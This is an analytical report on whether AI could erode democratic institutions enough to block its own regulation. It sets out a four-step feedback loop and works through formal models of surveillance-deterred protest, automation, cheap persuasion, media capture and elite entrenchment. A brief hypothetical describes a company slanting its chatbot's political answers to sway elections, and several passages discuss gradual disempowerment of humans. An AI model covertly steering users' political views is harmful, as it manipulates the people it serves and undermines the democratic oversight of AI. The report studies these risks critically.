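# Can AI weaken democracy enough to prevent the regulation of AI?

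## The claim, and the four steps it depends on

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with much the same institutions that regulate medicines or banks. Legislatures write laws, agencies fill in the details and enforce them, and courts settle what the laws mean, while voters and journalists put pressure on all three. Some economists, political scientists and AI researchers worry that AI could damage these institutions, through cheap political persuasion, surveillance or control over what people read. Damaged institutions would regulate AI less effectively, and those who gain from weak rules could do more damage.

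The worry has the form of a feedback loop with four steps:

1. AI gives some actor a new means of political influence.
2. The use of that means weakens an institution, such as a legislature or the press.
3. The weakened institution constrains AI developers less than it otherwise would.
4. The weaker constraint increases the actor's means of influence, and the cycle starts again.

This report calls this cycle the loop. In a hypothetical case, a company tunes its popular chatbot to give slightly more favorable answers about candidates who oppose AI rules, which helps a few of them win close races. The new legislature drops a bill that would have let outsiders inspect how chatbots handle political questions. Without inspections, the company can slant the chatbot's answers further before the next election. The loop breaks if any step fails. The tuning might change no votes, the new members might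 back the bill anyway, or an agency might already have the power to inspect.

Missing or weak AI regulation is not by itself a sign of the loop. A legislature still has all its powers if it debates an AI bill openly and votes it down because most members think it would eliminate too many jobs.

### Where the claim comes from

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, argued that AI, if it stayed unregulated and on its current path, could harm competition, privacy and wages, as well as political discourse, which he called "democracy's most fundamental lifeblood". He wanted people to understand these harms before they became "harder or even impossible to reverse", though he wrote that no conclusive evidence showed them to be imminent or substantial. His argument was theoretical, and formal models support the part about politics. Acemoglu doubted that more competition would be enough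 and looked to regulation for a remedy, but regulation gets harder to pass if the damage to politics comes first.

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible effects into three classes: effects on citizens' ability to make informed choices, on the machinery of elections and government, and on underlying principles such as accountability and the balance of power. It pairs every threat with an opportunity. For example, AI can spread falsehoods but also check facts. The computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad came closer to describing a feedback loop. Communications of the ACM's *AI Risks for Democracy, the Economy, and Civil Rights* quotes her as saying that recommendation algorithms affect political regulations and social norms, and that "those, in turn, affect the algorithms". The loop she describes could stabilize as easily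 as escalate.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, is the most explicit recent version of the claim. It argues that if AI tools erode public consensus and the enforcement of rules, society loses the capacity to coordinate its response to more advanced risks. The draft's 28 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, though a note warns that authorship does not mean endorsing every claim. It presents its account as a closer look at gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions. The draft cites Acemoglu's essay and no newer measurement for the link from eroded institutions to lost coordination, so that link still rested on theory five years after the essay.

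Other writers expect democracies to cope better. In a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yardımcı treats the risks as serious but avoidable with regulation, fact checking, human oversight and public understanding of AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, point to democracies that already resist concentrated power with antitrust law, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI. Both answers depend on working institutions, so they hold only while step 3 has not gone far.

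### The institutions, and some terms

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a US system in which Congress passes broad statutes and federal agencies turn them into specific rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Gridlock in Congress has pushed presidents towards executive orders and agency rules, so agencies do more of the regulating than textbooks suggest. The European Union has a binding AI Act with duties that increase with risk.

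Democratic capacity is a society's ability to form judgments about common problems and to act on those judgments through institutions it can hold to account. This definition follows Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who divide the capacity into two parts. Citizens must be able to form and revise their views without systematic distortion, and institutions must be able to register those views, turn them into decisions and answer for the results. A country can lose one part and keep the other for a while.

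Backsliding is a narrower term. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines it as removing the constraints that keep elected executives accountable, which are rules about who can vote, run for office, demand information from the executive or block its actions. Voters impose some of these constraints, and courts, legislatures, party leaders or the media impose others. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* likewise counts only processes led by the state. A company weakening a regulator is therefore not backsliding in this sense, however much harm it does.

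Entrenchment means using an advantage in power to make that advantage harder to remove. A government entrenches itself when it wins an election and then changes the election rules in its favor. A company could do something similar by using its political influence to block a law that would limit that influence.

There are also two kinds of capture. In media capture, a government or private interest controls the news outlets that should be scrutinising it. In regulatory capture, a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler thought this was normal, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him and argues that capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows more than its regulator. All three conditions hold for AI. A captured agency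 may still issue plenty of rules, so the number of AI laws is a poor measure of how constrained developers are.

Capture is hard to prove because, as Tran and colleagues note, a rule that matches one group's wishes may have been a good rule anyway. They looked for one form, information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Across 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for the same length of text. This is evidence against capture through comments alone, but it doesn't rule out capture through lobbying or private meetings.

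Regulatory capture also doesn't require AI. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a means of influence, 13 named advocacy, 10 named the steering of academic research and 7 named media capture. Tobacco companies could have used all four. An AI company that weakens its regulator in these ways fits step 3, but it fits step 1 only if AI adds to the company's influence, even if just by earning the money that pays for it.

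### Government as input, processing and feedback

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues locate the damage using a model from political scientists of the 1960s, who described government as a system for handling information. In the input stage, citizens send demands and facts to institutions by voting, commenting, suing, petitioning or protesting. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies weigh what they receive and decide. In the feedback stage, they publish rulings, explanations and enforcement actions, which people can use to object or to vote differently next time. Every working democracy has these three stages, and the four-step loop is a way they might be damaged.

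The connections between the stages matter as much as the stages. Suppose an agency verifies the identity of everyone who writes to it, and every letter is honest. Officials have long treated a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once AI helps everybody write such letters, the sign means little, and officials can misread the public although nobody has cheated. (Flooding an agency with comments is a cruder way to break the same connection.)

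The draft describes seven such failures. People who rely on a few similar chatbots may frame problems the same way, while personalised assistants reinforce each user's existing opinions. Agencies receive more submissions than they can read, and false claims spread faster than anyone can check them. Automated decisions become too opaque and too numerous to audit. Governments that buy AI models also adopt the developers' values. Citizens lose leverage over institutions that need them less for labour or cooperation.

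Most of these belong to step 2. The one about auditing bears directly on step 3, because a regulator that cannot reconstruct how a company's system reached a decision will struggle to prove wrongdoing. The last bears on step 4, because dependence shifts from citizens to the companies that supply the models, and those companies gain political influence. According to the draft, all seven are already visible "to varying degrees". But the loop needs effects large enough to change what regulators do, and an effect can be visible without being that large.

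### Who does the weakening

The claim applies most obviously to AI developers. For it to hold in their case, their products or infrastructure must give them political influence, they must use it against an institution that could otherwise bind them, and no rival (another developer, a union, a hostile party) must cancel it out. Step 4 then follows almost automatically, because the company that escapes regulation also holds the means of influence. In *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley fear that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the "façade of democracy" remains. The evidence so far is mostly about attempts to capture regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues map industry interference in regulation in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, but one of them, Zeerak Talat, says in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* that "we cannot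 draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of a say.

A government could instead be the one to weaken democracy, using AI to watch opponents or steer the news. This is backsliding in the strict sense, and steps 1 and 2 are easy to imagine because governments already have police forces and broadcasting laws. Step 3 is harder to defend, because a government that has silenced its courts and press may regulate AI companies very strictly in order to control them. This version of the claim therefore holds only if "constrains developers less" refers to the rules that protect citizens, such as limits on surveillance, or if the government and the developers need each other enough to leave each other alone.

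In the third version, nobody is responsible, and the harm is a side effect of mass use. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes public administrations that automate welfare decisions, treat criticism as a challenge to their authority and unite against it, while citizens give up or resist in scattered ways. The result is a "self-reinforcing cycle of democratic erosion". *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) similarly argues that AI makes citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent, and that deliberation suffers.

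In this version, millions of small effects must add up instead of cancelling out, and institutions must adapt too slowly to absorb them. Step 4 also needs a different mechanism, because no actor is growing stronger. Presumably weaker rules would let companies deploy more AI with fewer safeguards, and the side effects would grow with use. Theories of backsliding offer little help here. Grillo and colleagues avoid the word "erosion" because it suggests a spontaneous process, and every theory they review assumes actors who pursue goals.

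Societies adapted to the printing press and the internet, so they may adapt to AI too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that AI may leave years to adjust where earlier technologies left decades, and that it may weaken societies' ability to adapt. The point about speed doesn't depend on the loop, but the second point assumes that the loop is already operating, so it can't also be a reason to believe in the loop.

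A more radical objection applies no matter who weakens democracy. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies already fail to hold economic power to account, and that it is "simply delusional" to expect them to restrain AI. If that is right, democracies have little capacity to regulate left for AI to destroy, and regulation would fail even if AI did not weaken them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that policy has long favoured organised and wealthy groups, and claim only that AI can make this worse. The EU's AI Act is some evidence that democracies still have some capacity to regulate AI.

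### Why evidence for one step is not evidence for the loop

Most research bears on a single step, and findings about separate steps can't safely be combined into one causal chain. If one study finds that chatbots persuade voters and another finds that weak legislatures pass weak laws, it doesn't follow that chatbots weaken laws. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) explains why this kind of inference is unsafe even within one experiment. In one example, people read a news story about either a white or a Latino immigrant. The story about the Latino immigrant could raise both anxiety and opposition to immigration. Random assignment shows that the story had an effect, but not that it worked by raising anxiety, since it may also have changed beliefs about economic costs. Even randomising both the cause and the intermediate step would not show this without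 further assumptions.

Multiplying the effects of separate steps can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that in five of ten countries AI weakens the legislature by 4 points on some scale, but agencies make the AI rules there, so regulation does not change. In the other five, the legislature makes the rules, and each point it lost would reduce regulatory strength by a point, but AI has not weakened it. On average, AI weakens legislatures by 2 points, and each point lost reduces regulatory strength by half a point. Multiplying these averages gives a 1-point loss of regulatory strength, even though the true loss is zero in every country. *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* (Glynn, 2012) shows that such shortcuts can even get the direction of an effect wrong when the estimate for each link is sound.

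Stronger evidence would follow the same institution through several steps. For example, it would show that AI-driven influence weakened a legislature, that the legislature then dropped a rule it would otherwise have passed, and that dropping the rule benefited whoever had weakened the legislature.

### Slowing regulation and disabling it

The loop could also operate but do only modest harm. AI slows regulation when a law passes late or in diluted form but a later majority can still strengthen it. AI disables regulation when a lasting majority wants a rule, cannot get it, and cannot remove the people blocking it. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities, any of which may be temporary. Only disablement would justify the strong claim that AI can prevent its own regulation.

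Past cases give some reason to expect the milder outcome. Bermeo judged in 2016 that the backsliding of recent decades was easier to reverse than the coups of the Cold War, and that the dictatorships that followed were shorter-lived. That judgment predates chatbots and cheap automated surveillance, and it concerned governments, not companies. Delay also does more harm when a technology changes quickly. If a law comes three years late, the systems it was written for may be gone, or agencies and courts may already depend on them.

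## Models of how AI could weaken citizens' hold on policy

Economists have built formal models of parts of steps 1 and 2, using a few equations to describe citizens and rulers and derive what each would do. These models can show what would have to be true for AI to weaken democracy, but not that it is doing so. Rulers listen to citizens partly because citizens can protest, stop cooperating at work or refuse to support them, and AI could make each of these less effective.

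### Protest when the state can identify protesters

Acemoglu's protest model, from *Harms of AI*, has a small elite and a large body of citizens. The elite chooses p, the distance between the policy and what citizens want. Citizens prefer p to be 0, and the elite prefers a higher value, pE. A protest may force p back to 0, and is more likely to do so when a larger share of citizens turns out.

A citizen protests if the grievance, v times p, exceeds the personal cost of protesting plus the expected punishment. Personal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The state can detect at most a share ψ of the citizens at a protest, and it punishes each person it detects by an amount Γ. If a share q turns out and q is larger than ψ, each protester's risk of punishment is ψ/q, so there is safety in numbers. If q is smaller than ψ, the state catches everyone. Turnout settles where the last person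 to join is indifferent between protesting and staying at home:

v × p = q + Γ × ψ/q

AI enters the model as an increase in ψ, for example because cameras can now recognise faces in a crowd.

Suppose that v and Γ are both 1, that the elite's ideal policy is 0.8, and that a protest's chance of success equals the share of citizens who join it. If the elite announces policy p and the state can detect nobody, everyone whose personal cost is below p protests. The policy then survives with probability 1 − p, and the average outcome is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. At that level, half the citizens protest and they win half the time, so policy averages 0.25. If the elite announced its ideal of 0.8 instead, four-fifths of the citizens would protest and the average would fall to 0.16.

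Now suppose the state can detect 4% of the citizens. A protest by 10% of them can sustain itself only if the grievance reaches 0.1 + 0.04/0.1 = 0.5. A protest by 20% needs a grievance of 0.4, and one by 40% needs 0.5, because small protests are too dangerous and large ones need people who are very reluctant to protest. If the grievance is below 0.4, no protest of any size can sustain itself. The elite therefore announces a policy just under 0.4, nobody protests, and policy averages almost 0.40 instead of 0.25.

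| Share of citizens the state can detect | Policy the elite chooses | Share who protest | Average policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 4% | just under 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 9% | just under 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 16% | just under 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 |

Most of the elite's gain from surveillance comes in the range where protest collapses. Up to a detection capacity of about 1.8%, the elite tolerates large protests and gains very little from surveillance. At about 1.8%, it does better by lowering its policy from almost 0.50 to 0.27, which ends the protests. Above that level, every fourfold increase in detection doubles the policy that the elite can impose without any protest. At 4%, an observer would see a more moderate government and a public that had stopped complaining, even though citizens were getting less of what they wanted.

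Acemoglu reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, but two of the printed equations contain errors. Differentiating the turnout condition shows that turnout responds to policy at the rate v/(1 − ψΓ/q²), but the printed denominator has a plus sign. In the condition for the elite's best policy, the last factor should be p, not 2pE − p. With the correct minus sign, detection makes turnout more sensitive to policy as long as people still protest, because each extra protester lowers the risk for the others. The announced policy can therefore move towards what citizens want, as it does in the example. The printed plus sign instead implies that detection makes turnout less sensitive and that the elite moves smoothly towards its own ideal.

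The main conclusion still holds after the correction. The elite maximises p times the chance that the policy survives protest, which equals the average policy. Better detection reduces turnout at every level of p, so the elite could keep its old policy and do at least as well as before. Better detection can therefore never bring the average policy closer to what citizens want.

### What the protest result depends on

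The example also assumes that citizens coordinate well. Where several outcomes are possible, the table uses the one with the most protest, as Acemoglu suggests. But if everyone expects no one else to protest, nobody does, because a lone protester is certain to be caught. This can happen at any policy below 1 as soon as the state can detect anyone at all. The elite could then impose its ideal of 0.8 with almost no surveillance, so citizens' beliefs about each other can matter more in this model than how well the state can detect protesters.

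The model assumes that punishing protesters places no burden on the state. Adding such a burden wouldn't change the result at a detection capacity of 4%, as long as citizens still believed the threat, because nobody protests and so the state punishes nobody. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) reaches the same result in a model where the authority dislikes both dissent and the burden of punishing it. Each person chooses how much dissent to express, given how much they want to dissent, how bold they are and how likely they are to be caught. The authority can silence any population by tolerating no dissent, observing everything and threatening a punishment severe enough to deter the boldest person. Since everyone complies, it never has to carry out the threat.

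An authority rarely knows how bold its citizens are, and it may not be able to introduce such a harsh policy all at once. Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts out moderate and changes its policy in small random steps, keeping those that leave it better off. In one run with 100,000 citizens, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing nearly everybody would have been too great a burden, and by about round 250 it allowed all dissent. Over the next 500 rounds it gradually tightened its rules and increased its surveillance, and people censored themselves in a cascade that began with those who wanted to dissent most. Whether and how fast an authority reaches such harsh policies depends heavily on how much punishment people are willing to endure early on, and early defiance can stop it from ever trying them.

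AI could also make it easier for a government to punish crowds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues, without a formal model, that governments depend on police and soldiers who may refuse orders, and that they can't do too much harm to the people they recruit those forces from. Automated security forces would weaken both restraints. In the simulation's terms, the government would be more willing to try punishing a large crowd, and early defiance would do less to deter it.

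In Acemoglu's model, the state also never punishes the wrong person. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that real systems force rulers to choose a threshold for treating someone as a threat. A low threshold catches innocent people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. The article describes the result in China as cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening.

Such errors weaken deterrence even without a backlash, because punishment deters protest only if staying at home is safer. If, in the example with 4% detection, the state also punishes one in ten of the people who stay at home, the highest policy that provokes no protest falls from 0.40 to 0.30. This is still worse for citizens than the 0.25 they get without surveillance, but the errors have removed two-thirds of the elite's gain, which more accurate AI would restore.

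The model fits autocracies better than democracies. In it, citizens influence policy only by protesting, and Acemoglu writes that adding democratic institutions would not change the main message. That is plausible where elections are weak. But voting by secret ballot takes little effort and exposes nobody to punishment, so a state that can identify every protester still can't deter people from voting against it. The model therefore describes what happens once voting has lost much of its influence on policy, and explains little about how a working democracy would reach that point.

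### Automation and the need for workers' cooperation

A government with nothing to fear from protest may still need people to work. In Acemoglu's automation model, the owners of capital hold power, or a disproportionate share of it in a democracy. If wages and transfers together fall below the income workers regard as acceptable, workers withdraw their cooperation and become less productive. The owners can prevent this by paying the difference. Acemoglu interprets the payment broadly, as a stand-in for concessions to democratic politics such as giving workers more of a voice or lobbying less.

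Automation can make concessions to workers more or less worthwhile for the owners. Let I be the share of tasks that machines do. Output is K^I × L^(1 − I), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, and in a competitive market the owners receive a share I of output. As I rises, production depends less on labour, so losing workers' cooperation reduces output by a smaller percentage and the owners have less to gain from concessions. But automation can also increase total output, which makes a given percentage loss a larger sum and gives the owners more to gain from concessions.

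A numerical example shows how much the result depends on productivity. Suppose there is one unit each of capital and labour, the acceptable income is 0.6, and workers who withdraw their cooperation are half as productive. As long as workers cooperate, output is 1 however many tasks machines do. Acemoglu calls this "so-so" automation because it replaces workers without producing much more. Owners who pay workers 0.6 keep 0.4. If machines do half the tasks, owners who refuse to pay that much keep only 0.35, so they pay. If machines do 60% of the tasks, owners who refuse keep 0.45, so they refuse. The switch happens when machines do about 55% of the tasks.

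With four units of capital for each unit of labour, automation raises output a great deal. Wages alone stay above 0.6 until machines do about 80% of the tasks, so workers need no transfer before then. Owners then top up wages until machines do about 89% of the tasks, when they stop. Higher productivity delays that point by more than 30 percentage points but doesn't prevent it. Acemoglu shows that such a threshold exists for any amounts of capital and labour, because workers who do almost none of the tasks can't threaten much damage by working badly.

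This result depends on automation continuing. Acemoglu stresses elsewhere in *Harms of AI* that AI could create new tasks for people, which would raise labour's share of income. In this model, that would restore some of workers' leverage. The income that workers find acceptable is also fixed in the model. If it rose with national output, owners would have to pay more to keep workers' cooperation and would stop paying for it sooner.

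The owners in the model also act as a single body. Real companies would each prefer that others pay for social peace, so concessions could fail well before the threshold. But companies that sell to ordinary people would lose customers if wages collapsed, so they have a reason to pay that the model leaves out. Acemoglu also leaves out protest and revolution here, and the protest model leaves out work. If AI both replaced workers and identified protesters in the same country, it would weaken two checks at once, but neither model shows how the two would interact.

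### Cheaper persuasion with one elite

In a democracy, an elite usually needs majority support, whatever power it has over protesters and workers. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what an elite would do if AI made that support cheaper to create. In each period, the elite prefers one of two possible policies and can enact it if at least half the public supports it. The elite can also change the level of support, but the cost rises ever more steeply with the size of the change, so two small shifts cost less than one large shift of the same total size.

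The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next, so an evenly split public is attractive because the elite can then get a majority for either policy with very little persuasion. The elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50%, which Kunievsky calls a polarization pull.

This can lead an elite to undermine a policy that it currently favours. Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, and that the cost of shifting public opinion grows with the square of the shift, reaching 1 at 40 percentage points. The policy the elite wants now has 80% support, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next year. If it waits, it may have to lower support by 30 points, to 50%, at a cost of 0.56, so its expected cost is 0.28. If it lowers support to 70% now, it pays 0.06 today and an expected 0.13 next year, for a smaller total of 0.19.

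If persuasion is four times as expensive, the same elite does nothing. Moving opinion by 30 points next year would cost 2.25, more than twice what the elite would gain, so it would accept defeat and has no reason to prepare. Cheaper persuasion therefore makes it worthwhile to try to shift large majorities that were previously safe.

Kunievsky also proves a more general result, that an elite facing lower costs moves opinion at least as far in a single step. But the proof compares the two costs while holding the value of future opinion fixed. If the cost of persuasion falls permanently, future shifts cost less too, and the elite has less need to prepare for them. The numerical solutions avoid this limitation by recalculating the value of future opinion for each level of cost. In those solutions, the elite still intervenes across a much wider range of starting opinions as costs fall.

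Polarization here means how evenly the public splits over one question, not how much the two sides dislike each other. Even splits are common in healthy democracies. Democracy loses capacity in this model because the elite decides which side has the majority, even though majority rule still works. That isn't always bad for citizens, since Kunievsky leaves the elite's motives open, and an elite that wanted the best policy for everyone would use the same strategy.

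### A rival that can persuade too

The result changes in the second version of the model, where two elites with opposite aims take turns in power and whoever governs can shape opinion. An even split in opinion is now risky for the governing elite, because its successor can flip the majority just as easily. The governing elite may instead build a majority so large that the effort of overturning it would match or exceed the rival's gain. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". They protect a policy but only partly protect the elite, which may want a different policy by the time it returns to office.

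The cheaper persuasion is, the larger a majority must be to deter a rival. In the example where shifting opinion by 20 points costs as much as winning is worth, a 70% majority is enough. If the same money shifts opinion by 40 points, the majority must reach 90%. If it shifts opinion by more than 50 points, even unanimous opinion doesn't deter the rival.

A rival dampens polarization only while persuasion remains fairly expensive. When Kunievsky solved the model numerically over 600 periods, high costs kept opinion in stable, cohesive positions, but when costs were low for both sides, opinion again tended towards an even split. Neither elite could then deter the other, so both preferred a public that was easy to move. Competition may well stop either side from staying in control, but in this model citizens' own views constrain neither of them. This limits the reassurance in a common reply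 to worries about AI persuasion, that competing campaigns will cancel each other out.

These results depend on a passive public and on persuasion that is cheap enough to move large groups. They assume that no journalists, unions or independent campaigns push back, and that only the elite in power can persuade. They also assume that the cost of persuasion depends only on how many people must change their minds, whereas real campaigns usually find the last committed opponents much harder to win over than undecided voters. Accounting for this difference would make large majorities difficult to build and semi-locks rarer. Experiments with chatbots can test whether AI makes persuasion cheap enough.

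The polarization pull also depends on the elite's aims changing, so it fits AI developers poorly. A company that will always want lighter regulation has no reason to keep its options open. In the version of the model with one elite, it would spend enough to win a bare majority, if it could afford to, and then stop. If a hostile party might take power later, the company would have reason to build a larger majority as protection, so the lock-in part of the model is more relevant to it than the polarization pull.

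### AI rules are missing from the models

AI regulation is not the policy at stake in any of these three models. The policy is an abstract number in the protest model, a payment to workers in the automation model and a choice between two unnamed options in Kunievsky's. AI developers don't appear as separate actors either. Technology improves for reasons outside the models, and the rulers respond to it. The models therefore leave out steps 3 and 4, though they support steps 1 and 2 under their assumptions.

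If p in the protest model stands for the laxity of AI rules, the model gives some idea of what step 3 would look like. Citizens probably feel less strongly about inspection rules for AI than about food prices, so v would be lower. If v is 0.4 instead of 1, and nobody can be detected, the elite announces its ideal policy of 0.8, 32% of citizens protest, and policy averages 0.54. With 4% detection, protest disappears and the average rises to 0.80. On an issue that people care about strongly, policy averages only 0.40 under the same surveillance. Surveillance would therefore remove public pressure soonest on the issues where it was already weakest, which could easily include technical AI rules.

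Step 4 would also need a link from policy back to the technology, with weak AI rules this year increasing the state's detection capacity or reducing the cost of persuasion next year. Acemoglu derives a "precautionary regulatory principle" from the connection between damaged politics and weaker regulation. It holds that governments should slow the use of AI in advance in areas where the damage would be politically hard to undo, and political discourse is a prime candidate. The recommendation is reasonable if damaged politics does weaken regulation, but the equations don't establish that it does.

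A model by Gomes (2026) comes closer to a feedback loop, because its government invests in digital surveillance to keep political control while AI technology develops. In the numerical results, a deeply autocratic government can coexist with rapid AI progress in the long run, but only if its surveillance is effective. If the government is bad at extracting data from what people do, deeper authoritarianism goes together with a decline in AI technology, output and welfare. Such a government would undermine the technology its control depends on, and the feedback would weaken over time.

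## Models of when a political advantage becomes permanent

A feedback loop can enlarge a loss without making it permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end civilisation or human control over it, sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose both meaningful influence over the direction of society and every realistic means of regaining it. Growing dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. The same test applies to smaller losses, such as a legislature losing its power to regulate AI.

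### Loop gain

The size of the eventual loss depends on the loop gain, g, which is the share of an initial loss of democratic capacity that comes back as a further loss after one full turn of the loop. Suppose that each point of capacity a country loses weakens its AI rules by 0.5 points, that each point of weakening adds 0.4 points to a company's political influence, and that each point of influence costs the country another 0.6 points of capacity. The gain is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. An initial loss of 10 points leads to a further loss of 1.2 points, then 0.14, and so on. If L is the initial loss, the total is

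L / (1 − g) = 10 / 0.88 ≈ 11.4

At this gain the loop adds little to the loss. At a gain of 0.5 the total loss doubles to 20 points, and at 0.9 it reaches 100. At 1 or above, each further loss is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows until no capacity is left or something outside the loop stops it.

These figures are illustrative. The three fractions depend on the scales used to measure rules and influence, but the gain doesn't, because the loop starts and ends with democratic capacity.

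Real institutions also have thresholds. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators support an inspection law that needs 51 votes. If an AI company unseats four of them, the law still passes, but if it unseats a fifth, the law fails. The gain is zero for the first four seats and may be very high for the fifth. A researcher who measured the gain in ordinary years could therefore find almost none, even in a country that could lose its AI rules in a single election.

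The gain can also be negative. If weaker rules lead to a scandal and voters respond by strengthening the legislature, they reverse part of the initial loss. With a gain of −0.2, a 10-point loss shrinks to 8.3 points.

### Buying the silence of news outlets

The press is one institution that could help reverse a loss, by telling voters about it. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when a government can afford to prevent this. In the model, several news outlets have proof that the government is bad, and the government privately offers each of them a benefit for suppressing it. The benefit may be cash, as in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, or a favour such as a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. A single outlet can inform every voter by publishing the proof, so the government buys off either every outlet or none.

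An outlet that refuses while the others accept has the story to itself and gains the whole audience. The government must therefore pay every outlet the full value of an exclusive, although each would earn far less if they all published. Let n be the number of outlets, a the value of an exclusive, r the value to the government of staying in office, and τ what it costs the government to deliver one unit of benefit to an outlet. Buying silence is worthwhile only if

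n × τ × a ≤ r

Suppose silence is worth 100 to the government, an exclusive is worth 15, and τ is 1. Silencing six outlets costs 90 and silencing seven costs 105, so the government can afford to silence at most six. If courts and anti-corruption laws double the cost of delivering a favour, it can afford to silence only three.

A government that silences every news outlet also stays in office, because voters who hear nothing bad about it have no reason to replace it. Besley and Prat compared this prediction with data from 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, heads of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five outlets held more than three-quarters of the newspaper market, the averages were 10.8 and 5.3 years. Besley and Prat acknowledge that the comparison can't establish causation. Leaders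 who stay longer also have more time to take over newspapers.

The number of outlets can be a misleading guide to whether the media are captured. In a version of the model where outlets choose whether to enter the market, high entry costs make capture more likely, but a captured market can hold more outlets than honest competition would support. With the figures above, suppose evidence of wrongdoing turns up half the time and starting an outlet costs 1.5. Honest competition would support only five outlets. The government can afford to bribe six, and each bribe equals what an outlet would earn by being the only one to publish the story, so a sixth outlet opens to collect one.

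Difficult stories are also cheaper to suppress than easy ones. In another version of the model, outlets choose how much to invest in reporting, and the government pays only those that find the evidence. If only two newsrooms have the expertise to show that a company slanted its chatbot's political answers, silencing them costs 30, however many other outlets exist.

### What a few AI assistants would change

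If people got nearly all their news from four AI assistants, paying each assistant's owner 15 to stay silent would cost the government 60, well within its budget of 100. The owners would probably accept less. Besley and Prat expect owners with varied business interests to be easier to influence, and AI companies need permits for data centres and often want government contracts. An exclusive is also worth less to a company that earns its money from subscriptions for office work than to a newspaper.

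But assistants mostly pass on what others report. As long as readers still visit news sites, or at least one assistant repeats what it finds there, a government has more than four sources to silence. Models that people can download and run themselves add sources that no government can easily pay to stay silent. If each person relied on a single assistant, however, an assistant that had not been silenced would inform only its own users, so a government would need to silence only enough assistants to win the election.

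An AI company could also be the buyer, with a scandal of its own to hide. If it already owned one of seven outlets, it would have only six to pay, so silence would cost 90 instead of 105. (Its own outlet would give up about 2 in audience revenue, which doesn't change the result.)

The model does not show the advantage becoming permanent, because it has only one election and the government in it cannot change the number of outlets. A real government could use its second term to refuse broadcasting licences or restrict foreign ownership, which would keep the number of outlets low enough to preserve its advantage at the next election.

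### Why an elite may spend more in a democracy

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a political contest over many periods. It separates legal power, which constitutions and election laws assign, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. In each period, a small elite competes with a large body of citizens. The stronger side chooses the current economic rules and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power. Their power also varies at random, because nobody can predict when a large group will organise. The elite can increase its power by spending, for example on bribes or influence over political parties. Citizens could spend too, but none does because each has so little to gain from winning.

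Suppose the elite has ten members, each unit they spend buys one point of power, and democracy gives citizens a 20-point bonus. Each member then spends 2 more units in a democracy than in a dictatorship, which offsets the bonus, so the elite wins just as often in both. Members keep spending until one more unit would bring in no more than it costs. Because the prize is the same in both systems, they stop at the same gap in power between themselves and the citizens.

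The elite can do even better under democracy if a democratic constitution is harder to overturn than an economic policy. Extra spending may then win the policy and may also end democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson show that, under some further assumptions, the elite spends so much that it gets its preferred economic rules more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship, which they call captured democracy. Their main example is the American South, where slavery ended and former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept a system of low-paid plantation labour through disenfranchisement, violence and restrictions on workers' movement. The South remained relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century.

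AI companies fit parts of this model well. They are few, and in the model a smaller elite wins more often because each member has more to gain. They also expect large future profits, and an elite that gives more weight to the future spends more. If an AI law gives a regulator new powers, the model implies that companies will spend more on politics after it passes. In the simplest version, a moderately larger bonus for citizens even raises the elite's chance of winning, because it gives the elite more reason to avoid democracy in future.

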